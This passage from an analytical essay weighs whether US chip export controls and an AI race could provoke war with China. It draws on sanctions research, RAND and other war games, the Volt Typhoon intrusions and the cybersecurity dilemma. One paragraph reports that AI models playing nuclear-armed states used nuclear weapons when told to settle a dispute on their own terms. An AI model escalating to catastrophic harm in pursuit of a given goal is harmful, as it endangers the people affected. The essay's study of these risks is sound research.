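Economic coercion has a stronger statistical link to military conflict than hacking does. In *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict* (2007), David Lektzian and Christopher Sprecher found that two states were significantly more likely to have a militarised dispute after one had imposed sanctions on the other. They argue that when sanctions cost the sender little, it looks unwilling to do more, so the target holds out and the sender escalates.

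As with embargoes, earlier hostility could explain both the sanctions and the disputes. Militarised disputes also include threats and shows of force without any shooting, and few become wars.

Suppose two states have a 2% chance of such a dispute in any year, sanctions triple it to 6%, and one dispute in 20 becomes a war. The yearly risk of war then rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. In the earlier example of a very destructive war, a control did more harm than good once it raised the risk of war by 17 percentage points. At this rate, adding that much risk would take about a century. The United States and China have dangerous encounters at sea and in the air far more often than most countries, so their starting risk is probably higher. But nuclear weapons give both a strong reason to stop short of war, and the added risk would have to be many times larger for the chip controls to do more harm than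 good on this ground alone.

### Games about an AI race

Players seem less restrained in games about AI. The longest-running of these is Intelligence Rising, which academics have been developing since 2019, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). Its players represent governments and companies as AI advances over many years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on 43 games and reports that running them made the facilitators much more worried about direct military conflict over AI. Katzke and Futerman rely on this game for their claim that the runners-up in a race regularly end up fighting.

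The facilitators' worry is an expert impression rather than a measured rate. They also saw players portray the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, and AI companies as more reckless than either. These portrayals may reflect what the mostly Western players believe about China more than how Beijing would behave.

RAND has run a series of shorter exercises in which players advise the US president. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes one that was run six times in 2025. In the scenario, US intelligence discovers that China has a system, LING MAO, that automatically repairs software vulnerabilities, and American spies begin to lose their access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit US banks, factories and telephone companies, and the evidence suggests, but does not prove, that Beijing is responsible. Many players wanted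 to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining access before it disappeared, and some suggested stealing the model.

China's new system, LING MAO, was mainly defensive, at least at first. Its most alarming effect was to blind American spies, which fits the earlier argument that a country's good security can make its rival more dangerous. The players knew little about what LING MAO could do or how it compared with American systems, but they wanted to act anyway because they feared a lasting shift in power.

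Another exercise, which RAND ran four times with different players, began with a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* reports that the players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. In a third set, of seven two-hour games, China stirred up Americans' anger about AI before physically attacking AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* says the players struggled to identify who was responsible in time to respond. A government that had to reply within days might well retaliate against the wrong country.

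RAND designed its Breakwater game to study preventive action between the United States and China. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) lists the game's research questions, including when a competitor would use cyberattacks or military force to slow its rival, how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks players accept, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND's initial observations and hypotheses from the early plays can help direct further research, but they can't yet give a probability of attack.

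The instructions that players receive can decide the outcome of a game. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a game in which AI models played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The models avoided war when they set their own aims and when the designers gave one side extra nuclear weapons. When the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. The designers ran each version only a few times, and AI models are not human players. But a scenario about a race to AGI also gives players something to win, and may produce some of the aggression that its designers observe.

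### Access planted for a future war

The most serious evidence against a reassuring reading of the incident data is an intrusion that caused no damage. In February 2024 American agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for the Chinese state, had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water companies and kept access to some of them for at least five years. Many of the targets had little value for ordinary espionage, and the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or war. China denies involvement, although the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the hacking at a private meeting and linked it to American support for Taiwan.

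The United States has reportedly done similar things. In 2019 the New York Times reported that American hackers had placed potentially damaging code in Russia's power grid, partly as a warning.

In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a war game about Chinese cyberattacks on American transport, the Chinese side concentrated its first attacks on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days, while railways and airports kept working. Such a delay would matter most if American forces were trying to reach Taiwan. RAND's *Inverted Rook* (2026) depicts attacks on banks, ports and the power grid during an invasion of Taiwan, and warns that officials might not know at first whether the failures were deliberate or whom to blame.

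Planted access is consistent with the finding that cyber operations rarely escalate. Neither country has gone to war over it, and each may be more cautious because the other could cause chaos at home. But such an intrusion will rank as minor in a dataset based on damage already done, although it matters mainly for what it makes possible later. If the defender is about to find and remove the access, the intruder also has to use it before then or lose it, which is the reasoning that tempted RAND's players.

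The victim of a hack can't easily tell spying from preparation for attack, because both start with the same break-in. The political scientist Ben Buchanan calls this the cybersecurity dilemma. Suppose American officials discover Chinese hackers in a company that supplies power to a large AI data centre, and think such a discovery is three times as likely if China is about to attack as if it isn't. In a calm year, when they would otherwise put the chance of an imminent attack at 1%, the discovery raises it to about 3%. In a crisis over Taiwan, when they already put it at 20%, the discovery raises it to about 43%. Years of quietly tolerated hacking are therefore weak evidence that both governments would tolerate it during a crisis. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a disarming first strike, even if unjustified, could make governments quick to shoot in a crisis.

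AI data centres make the confusion worse, because an intruder in their power supply could be a spy, a saboteur carrying out one of the lower steps of the ladder, or a soldier preparing for a war over Taiwan. China might also mistake American companies' activities for the government's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private developer, as an extension of American state power.

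### Players, past rivals and leaders who fear a decisive loss

None of the cyber incidents in these datasets is known to have involved leaders who thought a rival was about to gain permanent control over them. The closest parallels are Iran, whose enemies feared its nuclear programme, and Japan in 1941. In both cases the side that felt threatened eventually attacked. Neither attacker faced a nuclear-armed enemy, though there was a remote chance that another nuclear power would intervene for Iran. The datasets are therefore most useful for judging what would happen after another theft or minor act of sabotage while AI progress still looks gradual.

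War games can put people in a situation missing from the incident data, but the players know they won't face the consequences. This could make them bolder than real leaders, or more restrained because neither their own power nor their country's survival is at stake. The players in RAND's exercises were also advising a president, so they did not have to give the order. Their willingness to sabotage LING MAO is good evidence that experienced people find the idea of a closing window persuasive, but it is a weak basis for estimating how many of them would act on it.

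The AI games also start from a danger that real leaders may not believe in. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss the more extreme claims about AI as science fiction, and Mazarr finds that most reports on Chinese officials' views describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that AI could bring decisive power, that the United States is about to gain it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states. A leader who gave each of these three claims a 50% chance, given the ones before it, would put the danger at 12.5%, which rises to 73% if each claim gets 90%.

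Such a change of mind could happen quickly, and American promises might do little to reverse it. Patell and Guest observe that breaking a promise might seem damaging to a country today but trivial once it has overwhelming power, and that later leaders may have different goals from the leaders who made the promise. They still think restraint could help if the rival is unsure, because it only has to reduce the rival's fear enough that attacking seems worse than waiting.
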